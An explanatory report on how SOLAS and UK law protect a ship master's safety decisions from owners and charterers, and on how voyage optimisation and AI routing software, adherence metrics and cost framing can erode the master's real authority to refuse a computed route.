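# The ship master's legal authority under commercial pressure from AI tools

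## The master's legal authority and the parties who press on it

The master of a merchant ship is its captain, who commands it and is legally responsible for its safety. International law gives the master the final say on safety and forbids owners, charterers (the firms that hire ships) and everyone else to interfere. But masters work within a business, where people on land choose the ports, buy the fuel and wait for the cargo. Some of these people now use software, part of it AI, that proposes a route, a speed and an arrival time and calculates the cost of any departure from the plan. The master still has the legal right to refuse the plan, but that right can be hard to use.

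The ship's master is a useful case for human oversight of AI, which often depends on a person being able to overrule a machine's recommendation. The master's veto is old and explicit, and masters use it under commercial pressure. After a serious accident, investigators ask what the master decided and who had pressed them to do what, so there is a public record of how well the veto has worked.

### Who runs the ship and who pays

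A ship's owner is often a company set up to own only that vessel. Many owners hand daily operations to a manager, a specialist firm that hires the crew and arranges repairs. Treaty law uses the term "Company" for whichever firm has taken on responsibility for operating the ship. The UK government's *MGN 610 (M+F) Amendment 1 navigation* (2025), a guidance note on the safety of navigation, explains that the Company may be the owner, a manager or a bareboat charterer, meaning a firm that hires a ship without a crew and runs it as its own.

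Shore staff are the employees of the owner, manager or charterer who direct or monitor the ship from land, and they can follow it closely. On international voyages of more than 48 hours, ships of 500 gross tonnage and over must report to the Company every day, and an automated feed of position, course and speed meets this requirement.

Most charterers take the ship with its crew. A voyage charterer pays to have a cargo carried from one port to another. A time charterer hires the ship for a period, often months or years, pays by the day and directs its commercial use. The tanker *Amoco Cadiz*, whose wreck is discussed in the history below, had a typical mix of parties. One Amoco company owned it and another operated it, according to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *In re oil spill by the Amoco Cadiz*, and a Shell company took it on time charter in May 1974. The crew was Italian. The ship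 was registered in Liberia and flew its flag, so Liberian maritime law applied on board.

Time charters differ in detail, but the usual division of costs is this:

| Item | Who normally bears it under a time charter |
|---|---|
| Fuel, port and canal charges | Charterer |
| Crew, maintenance, insurance | Owner |
| Time lost to bad weather or a longer route | Charterer, because the daily hire keeps running |
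| Time lost to a breakdown or a shortage of crew | Owner, because the ship goes "off hire" and earns nothing |
| Storm damage to the ship | Owner and its insurers, unless the charterer broke the contract, for example by ordering the ship to an unsafe port |

Suppose a charterer pays $20,000 a day to hire a ship that burns 30 tonnes of fuel a day at $600 a tonne. If the master takes an extra day to avoid a storm, the charterer pays another $38,000 in hire and fuel. If the master keeps to the short route and the storm damages the hull, the owner and its insurers pay first for the repairs, and the crew face the danger. The charterer saves money when the master takes the short route but is largely protected from the consequences if the route proves dangerous.

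A charterer can also try to recover the $38,000 from the owner. In most time charters, the owner promises a certain speed and fuel consumption in good weather. A charterer who thinks the ship was slow or the detour unnecessary may deduct from the hire or bring a claim, and the complaint reaches the master through the master's employer. Under a voyage charter, the owner usually buys the fuel and carries the risk of delay at sea, so the pressure starts with the employer.

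The contract limits what a time charterer may demand. The master must normally obey employment orders, which concern the ship's commercial use, but keeps every navigation decision, meaning one of seamanship or safety. Courts have had to settle whether the choice of an ocean route is a matter of employment or navigation.

### A prohibition and a declaration

Two international rules protect the master's decisions. The first, SOLAS V/34-1, is regulation 34-1 in chapter V of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea. Under it, no owner, charterer, operating company "or any other person" may "prevent or restrict" the master from taking or carrying out a decision that is, in the master's professional judgement, necessary for the safety of life at sea and the protection of the marine environment.

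The rule binds a wide range of people and covers a wide range of ships. The UK government's guidance applies it to all vessels, including fishing boats and pleasure craft. It also makes the master's own judgement the test, so an owner who reads the forecast differently gains no right to overrule the master. But the rule's verbs cover a narrower range of conduct. A shore manager who orders a master to hold course into a storm restricts the master's decision. On an ordinary reading, a manager who telephones to ask why the ship has slowed down, or who sends a daily table of the fuel lost by each detour, probably does not. The regulation also does not mention who pays for a detour or whether the master will have a job on the next voyage.

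The second rule comes from the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which requires each shipping company to run a documented safety management system. *Using the Master's Overriding Authority*, a training leaflet from the International Group of P&I Clubs, the mutual insurers that cover shipowners' liabilities, summarises section 5.2. The company's system should contain a clear statement emphasising the master's authority. It should establish that the master has "overriding authority" and responsibility to decide on safety and pollution prevention, and to ask the company for help when necessary.

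V/34-1 prohibits certain conduct by anyone, while section 5.2 requires one firm to state the master's authority in its own manual, where its employees can read it. An auditor can check that the statement is there, but can't tell from the manual alone whether somebody in the office has pressured a master.

Section 5.2 also leaves out an important party, the time charterer, who does not normally operate the ship in the Code's sense and so is not the Company. The section does not require the charterer's voyage instructions, or the routing software the charterer pays for, to repeat the declaration. V/34-1 does bind the charterer, and its phrase "any other person" is broad enough to include a software supplier. But a computed route does not by itself prevent or restrict anything if the master is free to decline it.

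The master has duties as well as rights. The International Maritime Organization (IMO, the United Nations agency for shipping) rewrote chapter V in 2000. The new text, *Safety of Navigation*, requires the master to ensure before sailing that the voyage has been properly planned. The plan must leave enough sea room and anticipate known hazards and bad weather. A master who sails on a route computed ashore is still responsible for it under this rule.

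### From the *Amoco Cadiz* to the present wording

Concern about schedule pressure on masters is older than either rule. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* hit rocks off south-west England on its way to Milford Haven in Wales. *Recent Developments in Tanker Control in International Law* (1981), an article in the Canadian Yearbook of International Law, reports that the master had strict instructions to arrive by high water that day, because missing the tide meant waiting five days outside the port. It also reports that he noticed in time that the ship was in the wrong channel, but carried on to avoid the delay.

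The *Amoco Cadiz* followed on 16 March 1978, when its steering failed and it ran aground in Brittany. It lost 216,000 tons of crude oil and 4,000 tons of its own fuel, the largest spill known until then, according to Resources' *An Oil Spill and Its Aftermath*. Some reports blamed the owners of the tanker and of the tug that came to help for losing time haggling over terms. EBSCO, a publisher of reference databases, gives a more cautious account. The tanker's master wanted an ordinary towing contract, while the tug's master insisted on Lloyd's Open Form, under which an arbitrator fixes the fee later and usually sets it much higher. The disagreement does not appear to have affected the outcome. Liberia's inquiry attributed the accident to the design of the steering gear. The *Amoco Cadiz* is therefore weaker evidence than the *Torrey Canyon* that commercial pressure wrecks ships.

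The later wreck nevertheless prompted governments to take up the subject. *Recent Developments in Tanker Control in International Law* records that IMO (then called IMCO) afterwards studied the whole relationship between masters and shipowners. A working group reported to IMO's Council in 1978, and the study also covered the constraints that owners and charterers place on masters.

IMO's *Resolution A.443(XI)* followed on 15 November 1979. It names no ship, so its link to the *Amoco Cadiz* is an inference, though a strong one, from the sequence of events and the shared subject.

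The resolution addresses money more openly than anything that came later. Its preamble states that "economic and other pressures" should never interfere with the master's decisions on safety and the environment, and that instructions from owners or charterers should not unduly influence them. It then invites governments to ensure that nobody constrains the master from taking a decision that the master professionally judges necessary. It also invites them to ensure that national law, collective agreements or employment contracts protect the master, with a right of appeal, from unjustifiable dismissal or other retaliation for using that judgement properly.

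An Assembly resolution of this kind is a non-binding invitation. Its ideas reached binding law by two routes. IMO's *Resolution A.647(16)* (1989), a set of guidelines on safe ship management, cited the earlier resolution. Those guidelines were the forerunner of the ISM Code, which IMO adopted in 1993 and which became compulsory in stages from 1998. Separately, on 28 November 1995, a conference of SOLAS governments adopted a rule on the master's discretion as regulation 10-1 of chapter V. The rule initially covered only decisions necessary for safe navigation. The 2000 revision moved it to regulation 34 and added protection of the marine environment.

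On 20 May 2004, IMO's *Resolution MSC.153(78)* replaced the old paragraph with the present wording in V/34-1, which has been in force since 1 July 2006.

| Text | Legal force | Decisions it covers | Job protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly resolution, 1979 | Invitation to governments | Maritime safety and the marine environment | Yes |
| SOLAS V/10-1, 1995 | Treaty | Safe navigation | No |
| SOLAS V/34, paragraph 3, 2000 | Treaty | Safe navigation and the marine environment | No |
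| SOLAS V/34-1, 2004 | Treaty | Safety of life at sea and the marine environment | No |

The 2004 change was part of a package on people rescued at sea. The same resolution obliges governments to cooperate so that a ship that has picked up survivors can land them with little further deviation from its voyage. The wording probably changed because a master's decision to turn back for a sinking boat, which uses the charterer's time and fuel, fits "safety of life at sea" better than "safe navigation". The new wording is narrower in one respect, since it no longer clearly covers a decision taken only to spare the ship or its cargo from damage, with no danger to people or to the sea.

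The last column matters more for masters under commercial pressure. The treaty rule includes the 1979 resolution's ban on interference but omits its protection from dismissal and any mention of economic pressure.

### The rule in British law

A treaty binds governments, but in Britain, as in many countries, it binds shipowners and charterers only once national legislation gives it effect. British law is an example of this, and it is about to change.

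The first instrument, the UK government's *Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997*, copied the narrow 1995 rule on safe navigation. The regulations took effect on 31 December 1997, six months before the ISM Code first became compulsory, and the government replaced them in 2002.

The rule now applies through the UK government's *The Merchant Shipping (Safety of Navigation) Regulations 2020* (2020), which cover British ships anywhere and foreign ships in British waters. The regulations require compliance with V/34-1 as amended from time to time, rather than reproducing its text. Breach is a criminal offence by "the person responsible", whom the prosecutor must identify, but for bad voyage planning the regulations name the master as the offender.

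Draft regulations for 2027 would remove part of that contrast. The UK government's *Consultation Document* (2026), open for comment from 2 to 30 September 2026, proposes to extend liability under V/34-1 to the Company. Under the draft, *The Merchant Shipping (Safety of Navigation) Regulations 2027*, interference becomes an offence by "the owner, charterer, Company and any other person responsible". The government's *Offences and Penalties Comparison Table* has "or" where the draft has "and". The difference could matter to an owner whose charterer interfered without the owner's knowledge. The maximum penalties and the wording of V/34-1 would not change. The government aims to bring the regulations into force during 2027.

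The draft also covers ships with fewer people on board, or none, and would let the minister exempt an autonomous ship from any requirement it cannot meet because of its inherent characteristics. As written, that power extends to V/34-1. Another consultation question is how far a remote operator should take over legal responsibilities. The suggested candidates are reporting, routeing and danger messages, and do not include the master's discretion.

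### The question the law leaves open

In the example of the storm and the detour that would cost $38,000, V/34-1 gives the master the decision, and the company's manual confirms it. Neither ensures that the master will see the danger in time, be able to defend the detour to an office that has a cheaper route on its screen, or get another contract afterwards. A master's ability to refuse therefore depends on more than the legal text.

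## How voyage optimisation software sets routes, speeds and arrival times

The cheaper route on an office screen usually comes from voyage optimisation software, which computes a route and speed to minimise cost, fuel or emissions within set limits. The software grew out of weather routing, in which forecasters ashore advise ships on their route. A master can decline either kind of advice, but people ashore choose many of the numbers behind it, and those numbers determine how expensive a refusal appears.

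On a hypothetical voyage, a ship has to carry a cargo 4,200 nautical miles. At 14 knots it burns 30 tonnes of fuel a day, so the 12.5-day passage uses 375 tonnes. Fuel costs $600 a tonne, and a time charterer pays $15,000 a day in hire.

### From forecast to proposed route

The software starts with a forecast of wind, waves and currents over the waters the ship might cross. Forecasters supply the data, and the routing company decides how to show the uncertainty. ABB's *Daily Route Advice* (2025), a sample sheet for a test ship sailing from Chile to Argentina around Cape Horn, lists the expected average wave height for each stretch and a height that the waves should stay below with 90% confidence. On one stretch off southern Chile, the figures are 3.6 and 4.3 metres. If the forecast is reliable, the waves will exceed the higher figure on about one stretch in ten. A master whose deck cargo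 might shift could reasonably want a wider margin.

The software then uses a model of the ship to estimate how much fuel the ship will burn at each speed, loading and sea state. Coach Solutions, a routing supplier, fits this model to the ship's sensor readings and its "noon reports", the daily figures that the crew send ashore. Errors in the model affect every price the program computes. *Increase shipping efficiency using ship data analytics and AI*, a Swedish research report, found that models learned purely from data can reproduce past voyages well, but predict future ones too inaccurately to satisfy ship operators.

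The third ingredient is the objective, the quantity the program minimises. In the simplest case, it is the number of days at sea multiplied by the daily cost of hire and fuel. Sailing slower saves fuel but adds days of hire. If daily fuel use rises with the cube of speed, as planners generally assume, the cheapest speed is the one at which the daily fuel bill equals half the daily hire. For the example ship, that speed is about 10.5 knots, at which it burns 12.5 tonnes of fuel a day, costing $7,500. The voyage would take 4.2 days longer than at 14 knots and cost about $36,000 less. If only the hire changed, rising to $40,000 a day, the cheapest speed would be 14.5 knots.

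A carbon price has the same effect as a higher fuel price. Burning a tonne of fuel oil releases about three tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a charge of $80 per tonne of carbon dioxide would raise the example's fuel price from $600 to about $840. An arrival window can outweigh both fuel and carbon costs. If the receiver needs the cargo in 12.5 days, the program has to keep the ship at 14 knots, however much fuel a slower passage would save.

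Masters rarely choose their own arrival times, speeds or fuel limits. *Energy efficiency in ship operations* (Poulsen, Viktorelius and colleagues, 2022) draws on more than 100 interviews and on time aboard five ferries and three tankers. It reports that on voyage charters the shipping company's operations managers gave masters the arrival time, average speed and maximum daily fuel. On time charters the charterer's managers gave the instructions. One bridge officer said that the office complained when a ship burned more than the limit and said nothing when it burned less. He also felt that managers relied too heavily on the theoretical fuel curve and often ignored good seamanship.

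The program also needs limits. According to ZeroNorth's *How voyage optimisation reduces fuel, emissions and risk* (2026), the company's product includes maximum wave heights, wind limits and restricted zones, which the user configures to suit the ship and "company risk appetite". The charter party (the contract for hiring the ship) adds a permitted range of speeds and fuel consumption.

The wave limit that a company enters ashore can determine whether a cautious master counts as following the plan or departing from it. Suppose a storm on the direct route brings waves of 4.5 metres. If the limit is 5 metres, the program proposes the direct route, and a master who goes around the storm departs from the proposal, which is called an override. If the limit is 4 metres, the program proposes the detour, and a master who sails the same track around the storm has complied.

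The program can use these inputs to search for a route. A common method divides the ocean into a grid, calculates the cost of each step between neighbouring points, discards steps that break a limit and joins remaining steps into the complete path with the lowest cost. In ABB's sample, the ship receives 53 waypoints, each with an engine load, a speed and an expected arrival time. The sheet lists the optimisation type as "Cost". The crew can load the route file directly into the ship's electronic chart. The sample includes a warning that no ABB route analyst has reviewed the route.

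Some services have a person review the route. Coach Solutions, for example, employs former sailors and meteorologists as advisers. Jessica Topal, a routing specialist at the supplier Sofar Ocean, says in MarineLink's *Human Judgement Critical to Voyage Planning* (2026) that a recommendation can be largely rules-based in normal conditions, but that no equation covers the risk of war or the anxiety of a crew.

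| Value | Who usually sets it |
|---|---|
| Weather forecast and stated confidence | Forecasters and the routing company |
| Fuel curve of the ship | Routing company, from the ship's data |
| Fuel price, hire, carbon price | Markets; shore staff decide which of them count |
| Arrival window | Charterer or cargo receiver |
| Wave and wind limits | Company ashore |
| Permitted speed and fuel use | Charter party |
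| Decision to sail the route | Master |

### Recalculation at sea and reports to shore

Forecasts change, so the program recomputes the route during the voyage, often daily. ABB's sheet shows an arrival time almost 26 hours later than the one in the advice issued a week before. Commercial news can also change the plan. The head of a tanker company told Poulsen and colleagues that its empty ships usually sailed at 10 knots, but that the office checked the market daily and might order them to speed up to 13 to catch the next cargo. Another crew crossed the Atlantic on "a middle course" while people ashore chose between six ports from New York to Houston.

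Some newer systems aim for far more frequent changes. Strong's *Bringing AI on to the bridge* (2026), in the trade magazine *The Motorship*, describes one used by the tanker company Ardmore Shipping. In 2025 Ardmore began fitting its ships with Neuro, a device from the AI company DeepSea that sends data between ship and shore with less delay. The resulting adjustments are small and frequent, such as slowing slightly or changing course an hour earlier than the crew might have chosen. Garry Noonan, Ardmore's innovation director, told the magazine that fresher data makes the guidance "worth acting on rather than something to second-guess".

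Noonan also called safety the overriding priority and said that officers must believe the advice matches the conditions they observe. After each weather-routed voyage, Ardmore calculates the time and fuel saved. A master can easily decline one small correction, but when corrections arrive steadily, the master has few obvious moments to reconsider the whole plan.

When the software only gives advice, the crew must still change the engine setting. DeepSea Technologies argues for automating that step because a captain can't be expected to adjust speed constantly. Under automatic control, the ship runs at the computed speed unless someone intervenes, rather than keeping to the master's last order until someone adopts the new speed.

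The office also receives data on the voyage. The Coach Solutions dashboard shows each ship's excess fuel and its distance from the advised route, with green, yellow and red thresholds. When a ship crosses a threshold, the software emails the operator and the captain simultaneously. The company's sample alert, which also goes to a finance address, reports 15 tonnes of excess fuel and an average distance of 37 miles from the advised route.

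### Optimisation, machine learning and language models

Much of this software is conventional optimisation, although suppliers often sell it all as AI. A typical route search involves no learning. Given the same forecast, ship model, prices and limits, it returns the same route, and if the route changes, an engineer can trace which input caused the change. *AI at Sea* (Reiner, 2026), a market overview, describes maritime systems as usually combining physics-based models, optimisation, rules and machine learning.

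Machine learning matters most in the model of the ship. A program learns how a particular hull behaves by comparing thousands of past readings of speed, engine power and weather. The supplier Syroco uses "grey-box" models, which combine the physics of ships and waves with sensor data, according to the trade publisher Riviera. Learned models are particularly weak as a guide to decisions about storms. Ships try to avoid severe weather, so the data are likely to be thinnest for the seas in which a master most needs a good estimate.

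Language models, the technology behind chatbots, have a smaller role on the bridge and are better suited to office work. Reiner finds that they can make manuals and fleet records easier to search or help shore teams investigate anomalies, but that there is little hard evidence of operational benefits. Marcura's *Maritime AI use cases* describes AI agents that act on the user's behalf within shore workflows. The company also helped develop an AI tool that reviews charter parties. Such a tool could affect a master indirectly by changing the speed and fuel terms that the owner accepts before the voyage.

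### What a storm detour costs

Suppose a storm lies across the example ship's direct route, and the master adds 300 miles to go around it. At 14 knots, the detour adds 0.89 days and burns another 26.8 tonnes of fuel. This costs about $16,100 in fuel and $13,400 in hire, or $29,500 altogether.

If the ship still has to arrive on time, it must cover 4,500 miles in 12.5 days, which requires 15 knots. Under the cube rule, this 7% increase in speed raises daily fuel use by 23%, from 30 to 36.9 tonnes. The voyage then burns 86 tonnes more than planned, at a cost of about $51,700. The charterer pays no extra hire, but arriving on time still costs $22,200 more than arriving 21 hours late. The charterer would choose the faster passage only if arriving late would cause more than $22,200 in other losses, for example because the ship would lose its berth.

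This result depends heavily on the cube rule, and Poulsen and colleagues note that researchers dispute how closely real ships follow it. If fuel use rose only with the square of speed, catching up would take 55 extra tonnes and cost about $33,300. A master who commits to the detour halfway through the voyage must sail the second half at 16 knots, which brings the extra fuel to 92 tonnes. An early detour is therefore cheaper, but the master has to choose it when the forecast is least certain.

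These prices all compare the detour with a direct passage in good weather, but a storm would slow the direct passage too. ABB's sample includes a stretch where the weather cuts the ship's speed from 13.1 to 7.9 knots. If the storm held the example ship to 8 knots for 600 miles, at the same daily fuel use, the direct passage would take 1.34 days longer and cost $44,200 more than planned.

| Passage | Time | Fuel | Cost above plan |
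|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, good weather | 12.5 days | 375 t | None |
| Detour at 14 knots | 13.4 days | 402 t | $29,500 |
| Detour at 15 knots | 12.5 days | 461 t | $51,700 |
| Direct, 600 miles at 8 knots | 13.8 days | 415 t | $44,200 |

The detour costs $29,500 more than the planned voyage but $14,700 less than sailing through the storm. The figure the office sees depends on how well the software models the loss of speed in waves and which voyage it uses for comparison. Neither figure includes possible damage to the ship or injury to its crew.

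### How the software records an override

ZeroNorth says that when a master departs from the proposed route, "the system quantifies the impact on fuel, arrival time and exposure." For the detour at 14 knots, this would show about 27 tonnes more fuel, a 21-hour delay and less exposure to bad weather. Including exposure is a strength of the product because it records something the master gained. But an office can immediately put a dollar figure on fuel and time, and has no market price to apply to lower waves.

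ZeroNorth adds that the master stays in command and that final decisions remain with "the vessel's command and operations teams", a phrase that seems to include shore staff. SOLAS V/34-1 is stricter because it protects the master's safety decisions from the operations team as well.

Other suppliers measure adherence, the rate at which ships follow the advice. In *Realised savings depend on execution, not just optimisation*, Thomas Hechmann of Sofar Ocean reports that one operator's ships followed about 80% of the advice on engine revolutions and 84% of the route suggestions across 1,400 voyages in 2025. Three of Sofar's clients accepted every route suggestion in May 2026.

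Hechmann writes that masters who decline the advice usually have good reasons, such as a forecast that doesn't match the sea outside or a recommendation that arrives two days late, so he does not treat a low rate of following it as disobedience. He also claims that regular measurement separates avoidable cost "cleanly" from necessary judgement. That is harder to accept for storms, because the record includes the extra fuel a ship used but not the damage it avoided.

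There is little public evidence that companies score individual masters on adherence. Kongsberg's *Optimising voyages and commercial performance* advertises tools that track departures from charter terms and compare performance across voyages, vessels and fleets. DeepSea Technologies' *Compliance and operational variance* calls measured compliance a useful indicator of how well optimisation is working. Both suppliers describe measuring ships, and neither mentions ranking masters or linking scores to pay and contracts. But a ship has one master at a time, so an office with a crew list can easily attribute a ship's score to its master.

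Bernhard Schulte Shipmanagement's *Every seafarer can have an impact on greener shipping* describes a trial in which an app called Signol gave each participating crew member a personal fuel target based on past performance, along with weekly feedback. Participation was voluntary, and the company stressed that the method had to respect seafarers' autonomy and privacy. The trial concerned fuel-saving practices and does not show how a company would treat a master who refused a route.

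Masters may feel the pressure even without a formal score. For *Can Crew Onboard Ships Be Incentivised to Go Green?*, Rehmatulla, Iyer and Nameghi (2026) interviewed 25 people, including nine captains and eight chief engineers. One captain expected that three months after a new system arrived, somebody would ask how much it had saved. Interviewees said captains could deviate from the ordered speed by about half a knot, but had to justify larger deviations to the charterer. A captain saw "little autonomy with weather routing". An engineer disagreed, saying the master has the final word because the master is responsible for safety. The sample is small, and the researchers do not claim that it represents the industry.

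### How widely ships use the software

Surveys suggest that tools for setting ships' speeds and routes are common but AI versions are less so. Few of the published figures come from large samples of ship operators.

The most relevant figures come from the research firm Thetius, which surveyed vessel owners, shore managers and some captains for DeepSea in 2026. In *What 79% of operators are missing about their optimisation tools*, Stevens reports that 75% of respondents used speed or power optimisation on most or all of their ships, but only 42% said their ships followed the recommended settings quite or very closely. The article gives no sample size, but every percentage in it matches a whole number of people out of 24, so the sample may have been very small.

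When asked what most limited the benefits of optimisation, 54% of respondents chose human or crew behaviour. But when asked why ships departed from the recommendations, 42% cited weather, 21% requests from the charterer or operator, and only 13% crew discretion. Some managers may therefore be blaming crews for departures caused by the weather or by requests from the managers' own side.

At a November webinar on maritime emissions technology, Riviera asked the audience how they optimised routes. 13% of the votes went to advanced AI, 54% to traditional weather routing and 33% to manual planning. Attendees were probably more interested in the technology than most of the industry, so the share using AI industry-wide could be lower.

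Broader surveys of AI give higher numbers because they include office work. Thetius and Marcura surveyed 130 maritime professionals for a 2025 study. Marcura's *Maritime companies struggle to scale AI despite high enthusiasm* (2025) reports that 81% were running pilot projects and 37% had witnessed an AI failure. Only 11% had formal AI policies, according to the marine engineers' institute IMarEST (2026).

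A 2026 survey by Thetius and Marcura found that 63% of maritime professionals used AI every day, according to The Maritime Executive's *Maritime Uses AI Every Day*. Of those surveyed, 72% said their organisations were using, piloting or planning AI agents that can take actions, while 15% thought their governance was ready for them. Marcura's Janani Yagnamurthy writes in *From Advice to Action* that 35% had a formal AI policy but only 25% had one that people followed. These figures cover all kinds of AI and don't show how many ships sail on AI-generated routes.

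Seventy per cent of the 2026 respondents said they would always check an AI recommendation before acting on an important decision, but 47% said they would check much less, or stop checking, once an output had proved reliable. On a ship, months of good advice in ordinary weather could build that trust without showing how the software performs in a severe storm.

### What the tools offer a master

Routing software can make a voyage safer, and its advice is sometimes more cautious than the master's plan. Weathernews' *Evolving Customer Demands Drive Maritime Solution Innovation* describes a master who planned a 6,842-mile ocean crossing at 40° north. The company advised a route at 30° north that was 138 miles longer. The northern route would have taken the ship through severe weather that forced it to slow down and burn more fuel, as in the fourth row of the table above. In such a case the safer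 route is also cheaper, and the software's advice supports a master's decision to avoid the storm.

Independent research suggests these cases are not rare. *How much can energy efficient voyage planning save*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, used eleven months of Atlantic data to compare optimised voyages with voyages at a fixed throttle setting. Planning speed and route together saved 14.22% of the energy. When speed was already optimised, the choice of route saved another 6.96% on average, and more than a fifth in the most favourable week. The gains were largest in stormy winter weeks, when going around bad weather helps most.

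Such savings are estimates based on comparison with a voyage that no ship made. Reiner cites a 34-day passage from Suez to China on which the supplier NAPA reported savings of $40,200 against a simulated standard route. Checks on real ships are still under way. The Maritime Executive's *ClassNK Joins Project to Verify GHG Emission Reduction With AI* reports that in August 2026 the Japanese classification society ClassNK, which inspects and certifies ships, joined a project to verify the savings from AI routing on an actual vessel.

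The records can also help a master whose ship arrives late. If the charterer deducts hire for slow performance, the owner needs to show what slowed the ship. Coach Solutions offers a voyage assessment for such disputes. In its sample, a ship burned 45 tonnes more fuel than expected, of which the assessment attributes 38 to weather. Without such a report, the master might have only the ship's log to answer the charterer's figures. The report's value as legal evidence depends on the contract. The assessment also compares the weather the ship encountered with the conditions the master reported, so the office can use it to check the master's account.

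## Why a right to refuse can exist and go unused

A master who never refuses a computed route may have good reason to trust it, may be unable to judge it, or may fear losing the next contract by refusing. The master's record would look the same in all three cases. An economic model of authority helps to separate them by showing how people can keep the right to decide but lose control over decisions.

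### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but often little control of it. The paper models a boss who holds formal authority and a subordinate who proposes projects. On a ship, the master corresponds to the boss and the voyage optimisation software to the subordinate.

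At first, all the possible routes look alike. The master studies the forecasts and charts and, with probability E, learns which route is best. The software, with probability e, finds the route that is best by its own objective. The master sails the best route if he or she knows it, whatever the software proposes, and otherwise accepts the software's proposal. If there is no proposal, the ship waits and nobody gains. The master therefore relies on the software's proposal in (1 − E)e of cases.

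Suppose the best route has a value of 1 to the master. The software's preferred route has an average value to the master of α, which is above 0 and at most 1. α measures how closely the master's aims match the objective and limits that people ashore chose. If shore staff lower the permitted wave height from 5 metres to 4, α rises for a cautious master.

Checking also takes effort. Aghion and Tirole leave its cost in a general form, but a simple choice is E²/2, which makes each further gain in certainty more expensive than the last. The master's net benefit is then:

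E + (1 − E)αe − E²/2

The first term is the value of the routes the master finds, the second is the value of the proposals the master accepts, and the third is the burden of checking. A little more checking brings a gain of 1 − αe, the difference between the best route and what the master could expect from the software anyway, and adds a burden of E. The master does best where the two are equal, at E = 1 − αe.

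With α at 0.8, a more capable tool has a large effect:

| | Tool finds a route half the time (e = 0.5) | Tool nearly always finds one (e = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Master's best level of checking, E | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Master's own knowledge decides | 60% of cases | 24% |
| Software's advice decides | 20% | 72% |
| Neither finds a route | 20% | 4% |
| Master's net benefit | 0.58 | 0.79 |

The master's legal right is the same in both columns, and nobody has threatened the master or hidden anything. The master checks less because the software's proposal is usually good enough. This can happen even when the master is a better judge than the software. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), which models people who receive AI advice, shows that a person may rationally accept the advice even when their own answer would be more accurate, because the improvement is too small to justify the effort.

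Overload and urgency strengthen the effect. If checking becomes twice as hard for the master, perhaps because a small crew leaves little spare time, E falls from 0.24 to 0.12 and the software decides 84% of cases. Aghion and Tirole also find that a boss investigates less when a decision is urgent. A master will therefore tend to check a plan received before sailing more closely than a route correction that is useful only for the next hour.

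The example treats e as fixed. In the original model, the subordinate chooses how hard to work and works less when the boss interferes often. Software doesn't lose motivation this way. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) also takes the AI's capability as given, but makes the human an employee of a company that owns the AI. Human effort again falls as the AI improves, even when the employee keeps the final decision.

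In their model, the formal right also has some value, because people have more reason to study a decision when they can act on what they learn. With the same cost of checking, the same 0.8 agreement of aims and an AI that succeeds 95% of the time, an employee checks with probability 0.24 when the employee holds the right to decide and 0.05 when the AI holds it.

### When less checking is sensible

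In the table, the master checks less and ends up better off. If the software's aims fully matched the master's, checking every route would mostly waste effort that the master could spend on other dangers. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of how people oversee AI agents, found that participants checked more when the stakes were high and deliberately checked less when they were low. But some lapses went unnoticed, and one participant started verifying more carefully only after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

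Masters can also concentrate their checking on the voyages where the software is most likely to fail. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on paying people to supervise AI. As errors become rarer, it costs more to keep people vigilant, because they spend most of their effort reviewing correct answers. The cost is lower when people can tell where the AI is likely to go wrong, as a master can when the forecast shows a storm.

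Some people may also check more than the model predicts. *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) reports a laboratory game about delegating authority in which those in control put in too much effort, and people often kept authority when they would have earned more by giving it up. Many masters may likewise value command for its own sake, but unlike the boss in the model, they also have an employer to satisfy.

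Less checking becomes dangerous when the master overestimates α. In ordinary weather, the cheapest route is usually safe, so a master might conclude from a year of good voyages that α is about 0.8. In a severe storm, the cheapest and safest routes may be far apart, and α might be only 0.4. With e at 0.95, a master who still assumes 0.8 checks with probability 0.24, when 0.62 would be best. The master's net benefit is then 0.50, the same as without the software in this example.

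A larger mistake makes the software harmful, and improving the software then increases the harm. If the true α is 0.2 and the master believes it is 0.8, raising e from 0.5 to 0.95 lowers the net benefit from 0.46 to 0.36. These figures depend on the simple cost formula, but *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. Workers who overestimate an AI's capability withdraw so much effort that a better AI can reduce joint performance, while underestimating it only slows the improvement. Their model concerns mistakes about capability, whereas the master here is mistaken about aims. A program can be excellent at finding the cheapest route within a 5-metre wave limit and still be a poor guide for a ship that should avoid 4-metre waves.

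Aghion and Tirole also assume that accepting an unexamined proposal is never worse, on average, than doing nothing, and they acknowledge that their result depends on this. If one of the options could cause a serious loss, an uninformed boss can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate provides evidence that the proposal isn't that option. A master can likewise decline a route until shore staff show how high the waves might be and how certain the forecast is. The veto is therefore useful even to a master who doesn't yet know the best route, if the ship can wait for an answer.

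### What a refusal costs

In the model, a master who knows the best route always takes it. On a real ship, an informed master may still hesitate because refusing the software's route costs money. The storm detour priced in the previous section cost $29,500. Suppose it protects against an accident that would cause a $20 million loss. The detour pays for itself if:

reduction in the chance of loss × $20,000,000 > $29,500

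The reduction has to be more than about 0.15 percentage points, or 1 in 680. If the ship must also speed up to arrive on time, the detour costs $51,700 and the threshold rises to about 0.26 percentage points, or 1 in 390. If the storm would have slowed the ship enough to make the direct route more expensive, as in the earlier example, the detour saves money even without counting the risk.

These thresholds are based only on money, and SOLAS V/34-1 does not require a detour to pass such a test. They also combine everyone's losses, as if one party paid them all. Suppose the charterer pays for the detour but would bear only $1 million of the accident's cost. The detour would have to cut the risk by almost 3 percentage points to be worth it for the charterer. A 1-point cut would not be enough, even though it would easily justify the detour for all the parties combined.

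Nobody can reliably read a difference of 0.15 percentage points from a weather forecast. The master may be right that the direct route is too dangerous and still have no figure to set against the office's fuel estimate. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI. It argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers keep the formal right to approve. A screen that shows the cost of fuel and delay but puts no price on danger frames the trade-off in favour of the direct route.

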